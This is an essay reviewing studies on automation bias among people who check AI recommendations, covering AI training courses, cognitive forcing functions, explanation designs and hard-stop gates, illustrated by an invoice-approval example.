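A course on AI is the easiest kind of training for an organisation to buy. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues (2025) studied 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of AI training, which covered what large language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the output critically. Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o, an older OpenAI model. Half of the physicians, chosen at random, could see the model's recommendations unaltered. For the other half, the researchers had inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases. Readers could easily mistake this trial for a test of the course, but all the physicians had taken it, so the trial can't show whether it reduced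 automation bias.

Physicians who had the error-free recommendations scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, while those who had the flawed ones scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The first group's first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases, and the second group's in 76.1%. These are averages over all six cases. If the flawed advice lowered reasoning scores only in the three cases that contained errors, the adjusted difference in those cases was about 28 points. Using the advice was optional, but about 70% of the physicians in both groups used it, according to NEJM Clinician, a digest of medical research.

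The trial shows that 20 hours of training did not make these physicians immune to bad advice. It does not show whether the training helped, because every participant had taken the course. Untrained physicians might also have lost 14 points, or they might have lost 30. The comparison group received better advice rather than no advice, so, as in the mammography experiment, the gap combines harm from wrong recommendations with the loss of right ones, in unknown proportions. The same research group has since tested warning cues in a 2026 trial.

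A trial that ended in August 2026 and is listed in the AEA RCT Registry enrolled 480 second-year students in 24 classes at three vocational institutions in Chongqing, China. The researchers randomly assigned each class to receive AI access, four weekly 45-minute sessions on a procedure for evaluating AI advice, both, or neither. Comparing the classes that received both with those that received only AI access isolates the effect of the training. Students in the same class share a teacher and influence each other, so the trial provides less information than one that assigned 480 students individually.

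The University of Warwick's *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations* summarises a 2025 trial in which students had a short lesson on AI before using ChatGPT. The lesson didn't significantly reduce how often they accepted wrong suggestions, and it led them to reject more of the right ones. According to OwnYourAI, a company that sells AI services, students accepted 52.1% of the wrong suggestions.

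The students seem to have become more suspicious of ChatGPT without getting better at telling when it was wrong. Such a lesson would look like a success if judged only by the acceptance rate. A longer course might do better, particularly one with examples from the reviewers' own work, but that would need evidence.

Knowing more about AI might make some people too sure of themselves. Neuroscience News' *When Using AI, Users Fall for the Dunning-Kruger Trap in Reverse* reports on research in which people who did a task with AI help scored three points better than a comparison population but overestimated their own performance by four points. Those who knew more about AI were more confident and judged their performance less accurately. A second study with 452 people replicated these findings. Neither study shows that a course causes overconfidence, since people who know a lot about AI may differ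 in other ways. Still, a reviewer who feels better prepared after a course may not be, and a feedback form won't reveal this.

### Thinking strategies that clinicians apply to themselves

Medicine has a longer tradition of teaching people to catch their own reasoning errors. A doctor might learn to ask herself what else could explain the symptoms before settling on a diagnosis. Medical educators call these habits *cognitive forcing strategies*. Unlike a forcing function in software, they usually depend on the doctor remembering to use them.

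O'Sullivan and Schofield (2019), in *A cognitive forcing tool to mitigate cognitive bias*, tested the mnemonic SLOW, whose letters prompt doctors to ask whether they are sure, what is lacking, whether the opposite could be true and what the worst case is. Doctors and medical students worked through ten online cases designed to trigger particular biases. Half of them learned the mnemonic and had to complete an on-screen checklist based on it for each case, so the intervention combined training with a forcing function.

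Those who used SLOW got an average of 2.8 cases right, against 3.1 for the others. The researchers had planned for 168 participants but ended up with 76, because three-quarters of the roughly 300 people who started dropped out or gave unusable answers. Even so, the result is evidence against the mnemonic. The researchers had hoped for a gain of about ten percentage points, or one more case in ten, but the top of the 95% confidence interval was a gain of less than half a case. The SLOW group also took only about 11 seconds longer per case, a difference that could be due to chance. Some participants may have just clicked through the checklist.

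In separate interviews, 20 doctors and students thought aloud while they worked on the cases, most of them using the mnemonic. Those who used it liked it and felt it made them more thoughtful and accurate. Their impressions do not establish that it improved accuracy, which matters for organisations that judge their training by what participants say about it.

Other trials have had mixed results. *Review of the Basics of Cognitive Error in Emergency Medicine* (Hartigan, Brooks and colleagues, 2020) describes several of them. Sherbino found that training medical students in cognitive forcing strategies didn't reduce their errors on computer-based cases. Norman found that encouraging junior doctors to slow down made them slower but no more accurate. Smith and Slack ran a workshop for trainee family doctors, but it didn't improve the trainees' ability to recognise when they were at risk of bias.

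Jenkins had more success in a randomised trial, in which mental health professionals who had learned about specific reasoning errors made fewer mistakes in diagnosing bipolar disorder in children. The trial used cases that tested for those same errors. This fits the Berlin experiments, in which practice showed people that they needed a particular check, and they got better at it.

Knowledge of the subject also seems to matter. Hartigan and colleagues describe an experiment by Mamede and colleagues in which deliberate reflection made junior doctors more accurate on complex cases but made medical students less accurate. They suggest that people may need enough background knowledge to benefit from reflection. For example, a new invoice clerk who thinks harder about a tax rule she has never learned may change a right answer to a wrong one.

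All these trials tested diagnosis without AI. Any wrong answer came from the doctor's own first impression or from the way the case was written. A reviewer of AI recommendations gets wrong answers from a system that is usually right, often with a plausible explanation. She might find the system's answer easier to question than her own idea, or harder if the system has a better record than she does. The trials can't show which, but they give little reason to expect a mnemonic to help much.

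### How long the effect lasts

The Berlin experiments followed people for hours rather than months. In the one with 88 students, trust in the aid dropped sharply after the early failure and took about 20 correct diagnoses to recover, but the students did not check less as their trust returned. Over two hours, those who had seen the early failure looked at 97% of the readings they needed, compared with 92% for those who hadn't. This suggests that people can regain confidence in a system and still keep checking it.

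The habit may not last through a year of reviewing invoices. The longest run of correct diagnoses in that experiment was 20, whereas a clerk whose system is wrong once in 1,000 invoices will typically see hundreds of correct recommendations between errors. In one study that Hartigan and colleagues cite, however, hospital doctors who used a structured guide to review their own patients' readmissions changed how they planned discharges, and the fall in readmissions within 30 days was sustained. These doctors were learning from their own cases while doing the job, which is closer to continuing feedback than to a one-off course.

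Weekly results on seeded errors can give the clerk similar feedback long after her initial practice. Her results then reflect more than the initial training, so the organisation should test the effect of that training separately.

A practical way to test the training is to train half of the team first, give everyone the same unseen test cases a week later and again after three months, and then train the rest. With a small team, this design can detect only large effects. If clerks' detection rates have a standard deviation of 15 percentage points, the difference between five trained and five untrained clerks has a margin of error of about 22 points, however many cases each clerk reviews. Testing every clerk before the training as well, and comparing how much each one changes, can narrow that margin considerably.

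## Making reviewers think before they accept

A clerk who has practised with the system's failures still has to decide whether to check each invoice. A *cognitive forcing function* prompts her on screen to think before she presses "Approve". It aims to change how she reaches her decision, though some designs also block approval until she completes the step.

The idea comes from medicine, where doctors use checklists and "diagnostic time-outs" to interrupt snap judgments. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) applied it to AI recommendations in *To Trust or to Think*. They argue that people form a general opinion of the AI and follow or ignore it accordingly, rarely weighing each recommendation. Explanations help little, because people take them as a sign that the AI is competent and don't read them closely.

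### Five designs

| Design | What the invoice clerk meets | How it might help |
|---|---|---|
| Answer first | An empty box for the amount to pay. The AI's figure appears once she has filled it in, and she can then change hers | She has an opinion of her own to compare with the AI's |
| Wait | A "processing" message for 30 seconds before the AI's figure appears | She starts working out the answer while she waits |
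| Ask for it | The invoice, with a button that reveals the AI's figure | She reads the explanation because she chose to see it |
| Partial explanation | The AI's figure with some of the working left out | She has to fill in the gap and may find that the figure doesn't fit |
| Challenge | A question she must answer, such as why the recommendation might be wrong | She looks for evidence against it |

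Of these methods, answering before seeing the AI's recommendation takes the reviewer the most effort. She has to review the whole invoice herself, so the AI saves her no time and becomes a second opinion. She can also type any figure just to reveal the AI's. If she has to wait 30 seconds for the recommendation, she can spend that time on the invoice or on her phone. If she sees the recommendation only on request, she can't follow a wrong one she never requests, but she also misses right ones. A partial explanation helps only if she can work out the missing part, and asking her to challenge the recommendation helps only if she can think of a good objection.

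### The meal experiment

Buçinca and colleagues tested answering first, waiting and asking on 199 online workers from Mechanical Turk. For each photograph of a meal, the workers picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate from a list of about ten, then chose a low-carbohydrate replacement with a similar flavour from another list of about ten. A simulated AI listed the ingredients it had recognised and suggested replacements, with the carbohydrate saving and flavour similarity of each. It found the right ingredient in 75% of the meals. In the rest, it overlooked that ingredient and suggested replacing the one with the second most carbohydrate.

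Each worker used two designs and answered 12 scored questions with each. The AI got three of each 12 wrong. Besides the forcing designs, two plain-explanation designs showed the suggestion and its explanation at once, and one of these also stated the AI's confidence when it was unsure. In another design, people worked without AI.

| | No AI | Plain explanations | Forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right ingredient, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
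| Right ingredient, AI wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Overreliance on the ingredient | – | 64% | 48% |
| Ingredient and best replacement, all meals | 17% | 35% | 33% |
| Ingredient and best replacement, AI wrong | 18% | 3% | 9% |

When the AI was wrong, people given plain explanations found the right ingredient in only 8% of cases, while people without AI found it in 49%. Forcing people to think before accepting raised the figure to 27%, recovering a little less than half of the loss, and reduced overreliance from 64% to 48%. On the full decision, which also required choosing the best replacement, it raised accuracy from 3% to 9%. Overreliance fell from 30% to 26%, which could be due to chance.

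Forcing made no significant difference to overall accuracy. If people did better where the AI was wrong and no better in total, they probably did worse where it was right. The averages give a rough idea of how much worse, because the AI was right on nine of every 12 questions:

overall accuracy = 0.75 × accuracy when the AI is right + 0.25 × accuracy when the AI is wrong

Solving this for accuracy when the AI is right gives:

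- with plain explanations, (0.56 − 0.25 × 0.08) ÷ 0.75 = 0.72
- with forcing, (0.57 − 0.25 × 0.27) ÷ 0.75 = 0.67

Forcing therefore seems to have lowered accuracy from about 72% to 67% on the meals that the AI got right. This estimate is inferred from rounded means, and rounding alone could put the fall anywhere between three and seven points. Given the size of the experiment, a fall of zero or ten points would also fit the data. The same calculation for the full decision gives a fall from about 46% to 41%. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, also say that forcing in this experiment made people follow fewer correct suggestions.

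Over 100 meals, forcing would gain about five right answers where the AI was wrong and lose about four where the AI was right. The balance would be worse with an AI that made fewer mistakes. Someone who accepted every suggestion would have picked the right ingredient 75% of the time, well above either group's accuracy, so an employer who cared only about average accuracy would do better without these reviewers. Forcing is useful to an employer who particularly needs someone to catch the AI's errors.

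The three forcing designs did not differ significantly from one another, but only about 45 people used each one. The experiment could easily have missed a moderate difference, so it doesn't show that a 30-second wait works as well as answering first.

The workers earned $2.50 for about 15 minutes and had little at stake. The researchers also excluded 49 people who kept choosing ingredients that weren't on the plate, so the least careful workers are missing from the results. Nobody answered more than 26 questions, which is too few to show whether the effect would last through a week of reviewing.

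*AI Watchdog* (2026), a paper on manipulative chatbots, cites an experiment in which three forcing designs, meant to make people think before accepting an AI's recommendations, failed to reduce the bias those recommendations caused. The 373 participants made decisions about psychiatric patients' risk of violence.

### When people give up their own answer

Answering first makes reviewers form an opinion, but they can still abandon it. In the meal experiment, people without AI found the right ingredient in about half of the meals that the AI got wrong. Those who had to answer first probably did about as well before they saw the suggestion. If they finished near the 27% average for forcing, many must have swapped a right answer for the AI's wrong one. The Swedish doctors and students often did the same when diagnosing eardrums.

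People seem more likely to keep an answer when they are confident in it. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) examines 206 cases in which 27 people had answered a question, rated their confidence from one to five, and then seen an AI give a different answer. They switched to the AI's answer 81.8% of the time when their confidence was lowest and 35.9% when it was highest. This relationship remained after the researchers controlled for whether the person and the AI were right. The analysis was exploratory and the group small, but it suggests that entering her own figure won't protect a clerk much against automation bias if she does it in haste, because she has no reason to defend that figure.

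A clerk's first answer can be valuable even if she abandons it for the AI's. When she defers silently, her employer never learns that she had spotted a problem. If the software stores her first answer, the employer can see every disagreement and have a colleague review some of them.

A stricter design never shows the reviewer the AI's answer to the question she is working on. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), people who saw a model's suggestions adopted 77% of the correct ones and 61% of the incorrect ones. The suggestions raised accuracy by 17.4 percentage points on questions the model got right, but made no significant difference on those it got wrong. Other participants answered smaller parts of each question without seeing the model's answers, and their results did not show this lopsided pattern. Under this design, an accounts clerk might enter the number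 of units delivered and let the software compare it with the invoice.

### Who benefits and who objects

People differ in how much they enjoy working through difficult problems, a trait psychologists call *need for cognition*. They measure it by asking people how far they agree with statements such as "I would prefer complex to simple problems." Buçinca and colleagues used four questions of this kind and split their participants into two groups at the median score.

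| When the AI was wrong | Plain explanations | Forcing |
|---|---|---|
| High need for cognition: right ingredient | 8% | 29% |
| Low need for cognition: right ingredient | 9% | 26% |
| High need for cognition: full decision right | 2% | 11% |
| Low need for cognition: full decision right | 3% | 6% |

Both groups became much better at finding the ingredient, but only the people high in need for cognition improved significantly on the full decision. The researchers conclude that forcing functions benefit such people more. A forcing function may get people to look at the photograph again without giving them the patience or skill to compare ten replacements.

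The evidence that the groups differ is weaker than this conclusion suggests. On the full decision, one group gained nine points and the other three. Judging by the reported standard errors, that six-point gap has a standard error of about four points, so it could easily be due to chance. A significant gain in one group and a non-significant gain in the other doesn't establish that the two gains differ.

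With plain explanations, people high in need for cognition accepted 77% of the AI's wrong ingredients, compared with 50% for the other group. The other group wasn't better at spotting the errors, but more often chose a different wrong ingredient, which doesn't count as overreliance. An employer who chose reviewers by their overreliance rate alone could end up with the people who make more mistakes of their own.

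Other studies have found mixed evidence on need for cognition. *AI Watchdog* reports that the forcing designs in the psychiatric experiment failed particularly among people who scored low on this trait. Vasconcelos and colleagues expected the trait to affect how much people gained from explanations on a hard task, but found no such effect. It is too early to give reviewers different screens based on a personality questionnaire.

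Buçinca and colleagues also report that people gave their worst ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most. Their evidence is that people tended to do better when the AI was wrong if they used a design they liked and trusted less. But people who trust an AI less will accept fewer of its errors anyway, so this correlation doesn't prove that effective designs are unpleasant.

On a five-point scale of whether they would like to use the system frequently, people rated the forcing designs only slightly lower on average than the plain ones (3.62 against 3.78), a difference that could be due to chance. They rated having no AI at 3.13. They found the forcing designs more complex, and people high in need for cognition objected most clearly, rating forcing at 3.44 and plain explanations at 3.75, even though their gains from forcing were the most certain.

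In Communications of the ACM's *Accepting AI's Suggestions Is Harder When You Think*, the psychologist Giuseppe Riva says that professionals in fields such as healthcare and law may be more willing to accept friction, while consumers typically abandon systems that demand effort. An employee such as an invoice clerk can't abandon the system, but she can type a random figure into the box, so her acceptance still matters.

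### Leaving gaps and asking for objections

De Jong, Paananen and colleagues (*Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making*, 2025) tested whether people think harder when part of an explanation is missing. In one experiment, 264 people looked for the shortest path through a network in which each link had a length, and in another, 210 people corrected spelling and grammar. Everyone saw a suggested solution, with a full explanation, a partial one or none.

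People relied less on wrong suggestions when they saw partial explanations than when they saw none, and least when they saw full explanations. If extra effort were what reduced this reliance, partial explanations should have worked better than full ones. The result suggests that, at least in tasks like these, a designer who already has a good explanation should show all of it. People high in need for cognition (those who enjoy effortful thinking) gained more from explanations.

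A challenge such as "Why might this be wrong?" is easy to add to almost any system, but there is little direct evidence that it works. None of the designs in the meal experiment included this question, although later papers sometimes describe the experiment as if one did. The SLOW checklist, which includes the question of whether the opposite could be true, did not make doctors more accurate.

Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) tested two related questions on AI-written plans. Many AI tools now list their planned steps before they produce a document, and a reviewer can check whether those steps make sense. The researchers gave 214 online participants five writing tasks, such as analysing product reviews or tidying the minutes of a meeting. Each task came with a plan and a draft from an AI model. Three of the plans contained a planted error (a wrong step, a missing step or a set of irrelevant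 steps), which carried over into the draft.

Participants read the plan and draft and rated how ready the work was to use. One group then had to pick a step and identify what the AI had assumed. A second had to pick the most critical step and say what would happen if it failed or changed. A third answered both questions, and a fourth only pressed "Proceed". Everyone then rated the work again and wrote feedback, which the researchers checked for mentions of the planted errors.

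People who answered the assumptions question relied on flawed plans less than those who answered the what-if question (p = 0.008). But neither question, alone or combined, made a significant difference compared with pressing "Proceed". The abstract says the assumptions question "most effectively reduced overreliance", though its only significant advantage was over the what-if question. The what-if question may have made people worse at reviewing the plans, perhaps by leading them to imagine consequences instead of looking for mistakes.

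An appendix to the paper makes the result harder to interpret. Its accuracy estimates, adjusted for differences between people and tasks, are 33% with the assumptions question and 52% with no question, although the main text ranks the assumptions group as the most accurate. The appendix also reverses the main text's finding that people were less accurate on tasks with errors. The analysis may have coded right answers as wrong ones, in which case the assumptions question would have raised accuracy from about 48% to 67%. But the appendix also gives two conflicting p-values for this comparison, 0.002 and 0.33. This evidence is too weak to justify an organisation adopting the assumptions question without testing it first.

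Participants rated the two questions together as more helpful than either one alone, but using both didn't significantly reduce overreliance. As with the SLOW checklist, people's opinions were a poor guide to whether the design worked.

### Making errors easier to see

Vasconcelos and colleagues offer a different remedy, which is to make checking easier so that people do more of it. They argue that people choose, perhaps unconsciously, between relying on the AI and engaging with the task, depending on the effort required and what they stand to gain. If a better screen cut each of the clerk's checks from three minutes to 20 seconds without making it less thorough, then at an error rate of 2% she would find an error about every 17 minutes instead of every two and a half hours.

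They tested this in five studies with 731 online participants, who had to say which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time. When it was wrong, its path went through a wall. Some participants saw only the suggested exit, while others also saw the AI's path as a coloured line or as written directions (such as "left, up, right").

The coloured line reduced overreliance only in the largest mazes, which were 50 squares wide. In small mazes, people could find the exit about as easily without it. In mazes 25 squares wide, it had no clear advantage over the suggestion alone. Written directions contained the same information as the line, but people had to trace each step themselves. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Overreliance Is a Problem. Are Explanations a Solution?*, a summary of the research, the directions did not reduce overreliance at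 any level of difficulty.

The researchers then made the errors in the large mazes more obvious by turning the line blue from the point where it went through a wall. The 15 people who saw this version accepted none of the AI's wrong answers. Each saw only about three wrong answers, so the true acceptance rate could be a few per cent, but the errors were very easy to catch.

In another study, people relied less on wrong suggestions when a right answer earned them 50 cents instead of one cent. The last study measured how much people would give up to make the AI's suggestion easier to check. They could earn 100 credits for a maze with only the AI's suggestion, or fewer credits for one with an explanation as well, and the software adjusted the lower payment according to their choices. People gave up about 19 more credits when the explanation was a coloured line than when it was written directions.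 They also gave up about 17 more credits for the line in medium mazes than in small ones.

On this account, forcing functions work by making it less convenient to rely on the AI. A clerk who has already worked out the amount to pay saves little effort by accepting the AI's figure, and a clerk who has to wait 30 seconds may as well look at the invoice. This would also explain why some forcing functions fail. If the clerk can proceed by typing any number, relying on the AI is still easier.

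Vasconcelos and colleagues think plain explanations failed in the meal experiment because checking them took about as much effort as doing the task. That is debatable, because the screen listed the ingredients the AI had recognised, and comparing the list with the photograph to see that one was missing took fairly little effort. Most people still didn't catch the error. They may not have thought to look for something that wasn't there, and a prompt could solve that problem where a clearer explanation might not.

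The maze results also depend on unusually good explanations. A path through a maze is close to a proof, because anyone who follows it can see whether it works. Many real explanations are much less useful. An AI system might highlight the part of a scan that influenced its diagnosis without showing whether the diagnosis is right. The maze explanations were also always accurate, and the researchers acknowledge that those from real systems often aren't.

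The blue line goes further still, because the software has to detect where the AI went wrong. A system that could detect that its path went through a wall could have looked for another path. In an accounts office, the nearest equivalent is a separate program that compares the invoice with the purchase order and the warehouse receipt, then marks any mismatch. This is useful, but it will find only the problems that somebody programmed it to look for. A clerk who gets used to the marks may also stop looking for problems they don't cover, such as a fraudster's change to the bank details.

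Making AI output easier to check does not always make decisions more accurate. One new interface for checking AI agents' work, for example, made people faster but not meaningfully more accurate. Organisations should therefore test clearer interfaces, as they would forcing functions, by planting errors and seeing whether reviewers catch them.

The two remedies can also work together. The system could put the warehouse receipt next to the invoice and ask the clerk to type in the number of units received before it shows its recommendation. This takes a few seconds, and she can't do it properly without reading the receipt. It also guards against the "looking but not seeing" of the spacecraft experiment. None of the experiments above tested this combination, so it needs a trial.

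Such a trial should include a group that gets only a pause. In a 2022 post on a Columbia University statistics blog, a writer identified as Jessica points out that the effect of a simple forcing function is a useful baseline because it shows how much people improve just by paying attention. Any new screen may make reviewers pay attention for a while. If reviewers catch no more seeded errors with an elaborate explanation than with a ten-second wait, the explanation itself probably isn't helping.

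## Building gates that block unchecked approval

A *hard gate* blocks approval until someone meets a stated condition, and the reviewer can't dismiss it alone. This is stricter than requiring a clerk to type a figure before she sees the AI's, because she can meet that requirement by typing anything. A *soft gate* is a warning or prompt that the reviewer can dismiss to proceed.

Most of the evidence on both kinds of gate comes from hospitals, where the software doctors use to order drugs and tests often interrupts them with alerts. Hospitals call the two kinds hard stops and soft stops. *Efficacy and unintended consequences of hard-stop alerts in electronic health record systems* (Powers, Shiffman and colleagues, 2018) counts an alert as a hard stop only if it prevents the action altogether or requires a third party to override it. Soft stops are easy to ignore, and clinicians override between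 49% and 96% of drug safety alerts, according to research cited in *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes*.

### What software can enforce

Software can block an action if it can check the required condition itself. A payment system can reject any invoice that has no purchase order number. In hospitals, staff scan a barcode on the patient's wristband before giving care. *Developing updated and new guidance to promote reliable patient identification* (Weatherford, Grauer and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis of blood samples that staff had labelled with the wrong patient's name. These errors were more than three times as common in facilities that identified patients manually as in those that used electronic identification.

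Staff can still get past this gate by scanning a copy of the wristband away from the bedside, because the scanner confirms only that someone scanned the right code. Scanning the veins in the patient's palm would prevent this, because the patient has to be there.

No scanner can check whether a person is paying attention. Software can record that the clerk opened a delivery note and kept it on screen for 40 seconds, but not whether she read it. A gate that made people open the evidence would not have helped the students in the spacecraft experiment who looked at it but didn't take it in. Reichenbach and colleagues report that in earlier experiments with the same simulation, up to half of the people who followed a wrong diagnosis had looked at all the information that contradicted it.

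Having people carry out the recommended action by hand doesn't ensure that they check it either. Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, had 56 engineering students manage faults in that simulation, either unaided or with one of three aids. One aid only diagnosed the fault, another also listed the steps to fix it, and the third carried out the steps once the student confirmed them. Automation bias did not depend on how much of the work the aid did. The groups were small, so the study could have missed a modest difference, but there is little reason to think that a clerk who has to retype the AI's figure into the payment system will check it.

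### Types of gate and the ways past them

A hurried reviewer will tend to find the cheapest act that satisfies a gate. A designer can look for it first.

| Gate | What it enforces | Cheapest way past it |
|---|---|---|
| Open the evidence | The clerk has displayed the purchase order | Open it and close it unread |
| Wait | The "Approve" button has stayed grey for 20 seconds | Look at something else for 20 seconds |
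| Confirm | She has ticked a box to say that she checked | Tick the box |
| Enter a value | She has typed the number of units received | Copy the number from the invoice |
| Give a reason | She has written why the payment is right | Paste the same sentence every time |
| Match a record | The warehouse system holds a receipt for this order | Attach any receipt that fits |
| Second approval | A colleague has also approved | Ask a colleague who won't look |

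A tick box is a soft gate, because satisfying it takes the same click as dismissing it. Doctors sometimes order a drug or test in the wrong patient's record, and *Understanding and preventing wrong-patient electronic orders* (Adelman, Kalkut and colleagues, 2013) compared a click-to-confirm gate against this error with one that required typing. According to Columbia University's *Our Impact*, the first displayed the patient's name, gender and age for the clinician to confirm with one click, while the second blocked the order screen until the clinician typed the patient's initials, gender and age.

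The trial covered 4,028 clinicians and 901,776 ordering sessions. Compared with no intervention, requiring a click reduced the odds of an apparent wrong-patient order by 16% (95% confidence interval 2% to 28%), and requiring typing reduced them by 40% (29% to 50%). Both designs used the same few facts, so having to type them seems to have helped more than having to look at them.

Typing didn't guarantee a check, however. *Preventing Wrong-Patient Electronic Orders in the Emergency Department* describes a similar gate, a pop-up that covered about three-quarters of the screen and left the patient's details visible behind it. A clinician in the wrong record could copy the initials and year of birth from there, and the software would accept them because they matched the open record. The gate could catch her mistake only if she typed the details of the patient she had in mind. Adelman's result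 suggests that enough clinicians do this for an imperfect gate to be worth having.

To measure wrong-patient orders, the trial's researchers counted orders that a clinician cancelled within ten minutes and then placed for a different patient within the next ten. When they checked such events with clinicians in an earlier phase, 76% had been real wrong-patient orders. But the measure leaves out mistakes that nobody noticed, which are the ones a reviewer of AI recommendations most needs to catch.

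Having to write down the grounds for a decision may also help. In *Mandatory adherence to diagnostic protocol increases the yield of CTPA*, doctors who wanted a CT scan for a suspected blood clot in the lung had to write the patient's risk score and any blood test result on the request form. The share of scans that found a clot rose from 23.0% in an earlier group of patients to 29.6% among 249 patients after the change. This was a before-and-after comparison, and the second figure alone has a margin of error of almost six points, so the true gain could be small. Doctors could also still order a scan that the recorded evidence didn't support. Seven patients had one even though both their score and blood test were low, and none of them had a clot.

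Some laws require a second person's approval, but both people can share the same bias, and the second check is often a formality. In observations described in *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking*, a 2026 review, nurses who had to check certain medicines in pairs did so more than 90% of the time, but only about 1% of the checks were fully independent. Usually the second nurse already knew what the first had found, and such checks did not significantly reduce medication errors. Software can enforce some independence by hiding the first reviewer's decision and the AI's recommendation until the second reviewer has entered a decision.

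### What happened when hospitals blocked orders

*Unintended effects of a computerized physician order entry nearly hard-stop alert* (Strom, Schinnar and Aberra, 2010) describes a randomised trial of a block at two Philadelphia hospitals. Warfarin, a drug that prevents blood clots, can cause severe bleeding in patients who also take the antibiotic trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole. The researchers assigned 1,981 clinicians to two groups. When clinicians in the control group ordered the two drugs together, a pharmacist phoned them, which was the hospitals' usual practice. Clinicians in the other group saw a pop-up saying that the order could not go through.

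According to HealthExec's *AIM Feature*, clinicians could get past the block only by entering that the antibiotic was meant to prevent a particular type of pneumonia, or by phoning the pharmacist. Penn Medicine calls this a "nearly hard stop" because clinicians could get past it, but by a method that the researchers had deliberately made inconvenient.

Clinicians who encountered the block gave the desired response to 57.2% of alerts (111 of 194), compared with 13.5% (20 of 148) in the control group. The hospitals' ethics board had at first objected to the trial because it thought the block so obviously useful that a control group without it would be unethical. After six months, the board stopped the trial because four patients in the blocked group had waited for a drug they needed, two for warfarin and two for the antibiotic. None came to harm, and the hospitals went back to the pharmacist's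 call.

The trial defined the "desired response" as not reordering the drug within ten minutes, so a clinician who gave up on a drug that her patient urgently needed would have counted as a success. The 57.2% may therefore include orders that should have gone ahead, and the main result can't show how many. Four delays in 194 alerts is about 2%, counting only the delays that someone identified. An accounts team that judged a gate by the fall in approvals would make the same mistake, so it should count delayed payments separately.

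The trial tested a block on clinicians' own orders, not on AI recommendations. The software blocked only the combination of two named drugs, and a clinician could clear the block by dropping one. A gate on AI recommendations usually can't distinguish the wrong ones from the right ones. If the system is wrong 2% of the time, the gate stops 98 right recommendations for every two wrong ones, and the reviewer still has to find the errors. The fourfold difference is therefore weak evidence of how many AI errors a gate would catch.

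The practical lessons do transfer. A block can change behaviour much more than a colleague's phone call, but it will sometimes stop something urgent, and a list of exceptions written in advance will miss some. Some of the clinicians whose patients went without a needed drug may also have shown automation bias by following the software's objection without weighing it against the patient's condition.

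Powers and colleagues reviewed 32 studies of hard stops, most of which interrupted someone ordering a drug or test. Hard stops did better than soft stops in three of the four studies that compared them. In the fourth, on renewing orders to restrain patients, the two did equally well and both were better than no alert. TechTarget's *Hard Stops in EHRs, Clinical Decision Support Can Improve Care*, a news report on the review, adds that only one of the comparisons measured an effect on the delivery of care, the money saved on duplicate laboratory tests. None compared how often patients came to harm. Hard stops probably change what clinicians order more reliably than soft stops, but these comparisons don't show whether patients are safer.

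Eleven of the studies reported unintended consequences, and some users avoided the blocked workflow. One hospital added a hard stop to a template for clinical notes so that doctors would have to record the purpose of chemotherapy. They recorded it no more often than before, and said that they avoided the template because of the hard stops. In another study, users seem to have entered false values to stay below the threshold that triggered the stop. Doctors who faced a compulsory pain assessment often took the fastest route through it, even when this produced contradictory records. A gate that prompts false entries can do more damage than no gate, because other people later rely on those entries. Clinicians accepted hard stops better where they had helped to design them and where developers responded quickly to complaints. One study attributed the good reception of its hard stops to how rarely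 they appeared.

### Why rejecting must not cost more than accepting

A required step can also push reviewers towards the wrong answer. In the greenhouse gas experiment by Beck and colleagues, workers who had to type the right value whenever they rejected a figure accepted more of the wrong figures.

The same thing happens in surveys, where people learn that a "yes" brings follow-up questions and begin to answer "no". A simple model shows why. Suppose the clerk thinks there is a probability p that a recommendation is wrong. Catching an error is worth V minutes of her time to her, rejecting a right recommendation costs her W minutes of trouble, and the gate adds d minutes of work to every rejection. She gains from rejecting only if

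p > (W + d) ÷ (V + W)

If V is 10 and W is 5, she rejects any invoice she thinks is more than 33% likely to be wrong. If each rejection also requires three minutes of typing, the threshold rises to 53%, so she approves even an invoice she thinks is as likely to be wrong as right. Her ability to tell good invoices from bad ones hasn't changed. She accepts more of both, as the workers did, which is why their accuracy didn't fall. But a company that employs her to catch errors is worse off, because she now catches fewer of them.

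Participants spent about nine minutes checking, and the researchers suspect the effect could grow in a longer task as the typing becomes more tiresome. They recommend splitting the work, so that some people judge whether a figure is right and others correct the wrong ones. The invoice clerk would click "Reject" once to send the invoice to a colleague, who would work out the right amount and contact the supplier.

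Designers must ensure that rejecting a recommendation takes the reviewer no more effort than accepting it, including any effort after the click. If every rejection brings an angry call from a supplier or a question from her manager, rejecting is still harder even when the buttons are equally easy to press. People may also want more certainty before they disagree with a machine than before they agree with it. Günzler and Manzey, in *Asymmetries in Human Tolerance of Uncertainty in Interaction with Alarm Systems*, note evidence that people accept a little uncertainty when they comply with an alarm but not when they contradict it.

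This rule conflicts with some sensible record-keeping. The UK regulator wants organisations to log the reason for each override of an AI system, but Beck's experiment is evidence against adding a text box that appears only on rejection. Organisations can avoid the problem by showing a short list of reasons for both approvals and rejections, or by having the colleague who handles the rejection write up the reason.

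If rejecting recommendations is easy, reviewers will also reject more correct ones. Where a wrongly delayed payment is expensive, the colleague can clear it before it causes trouble. The company then bears the cost, without making the clerk less willing to speak up.

### Specifying a gate

The invoice clerk's company keeps paying for goods that never arrived. Its delivery notes are handwritten, and the software often misreads them. The company decides to require the number of units received before anyone can approve a payment.

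| Part of the gate | Specification |
|---|---|
| Error to catch | The supplier bills for more units than the warehouse received |
| Condition | The clerk types the number of units shown on the delivery note |
| Hidden until then | The quantity on the invoice and the AI's recommendation |
| Blocked until then | Both "Approve" and "Reject" |
| If the numbers differ | The invoice goes to a colleague and the clerk moves on |
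| If the note is missing or illegible | One click sends the invoice to the same colleague |
| Override | A duty supervisor, from his own login |

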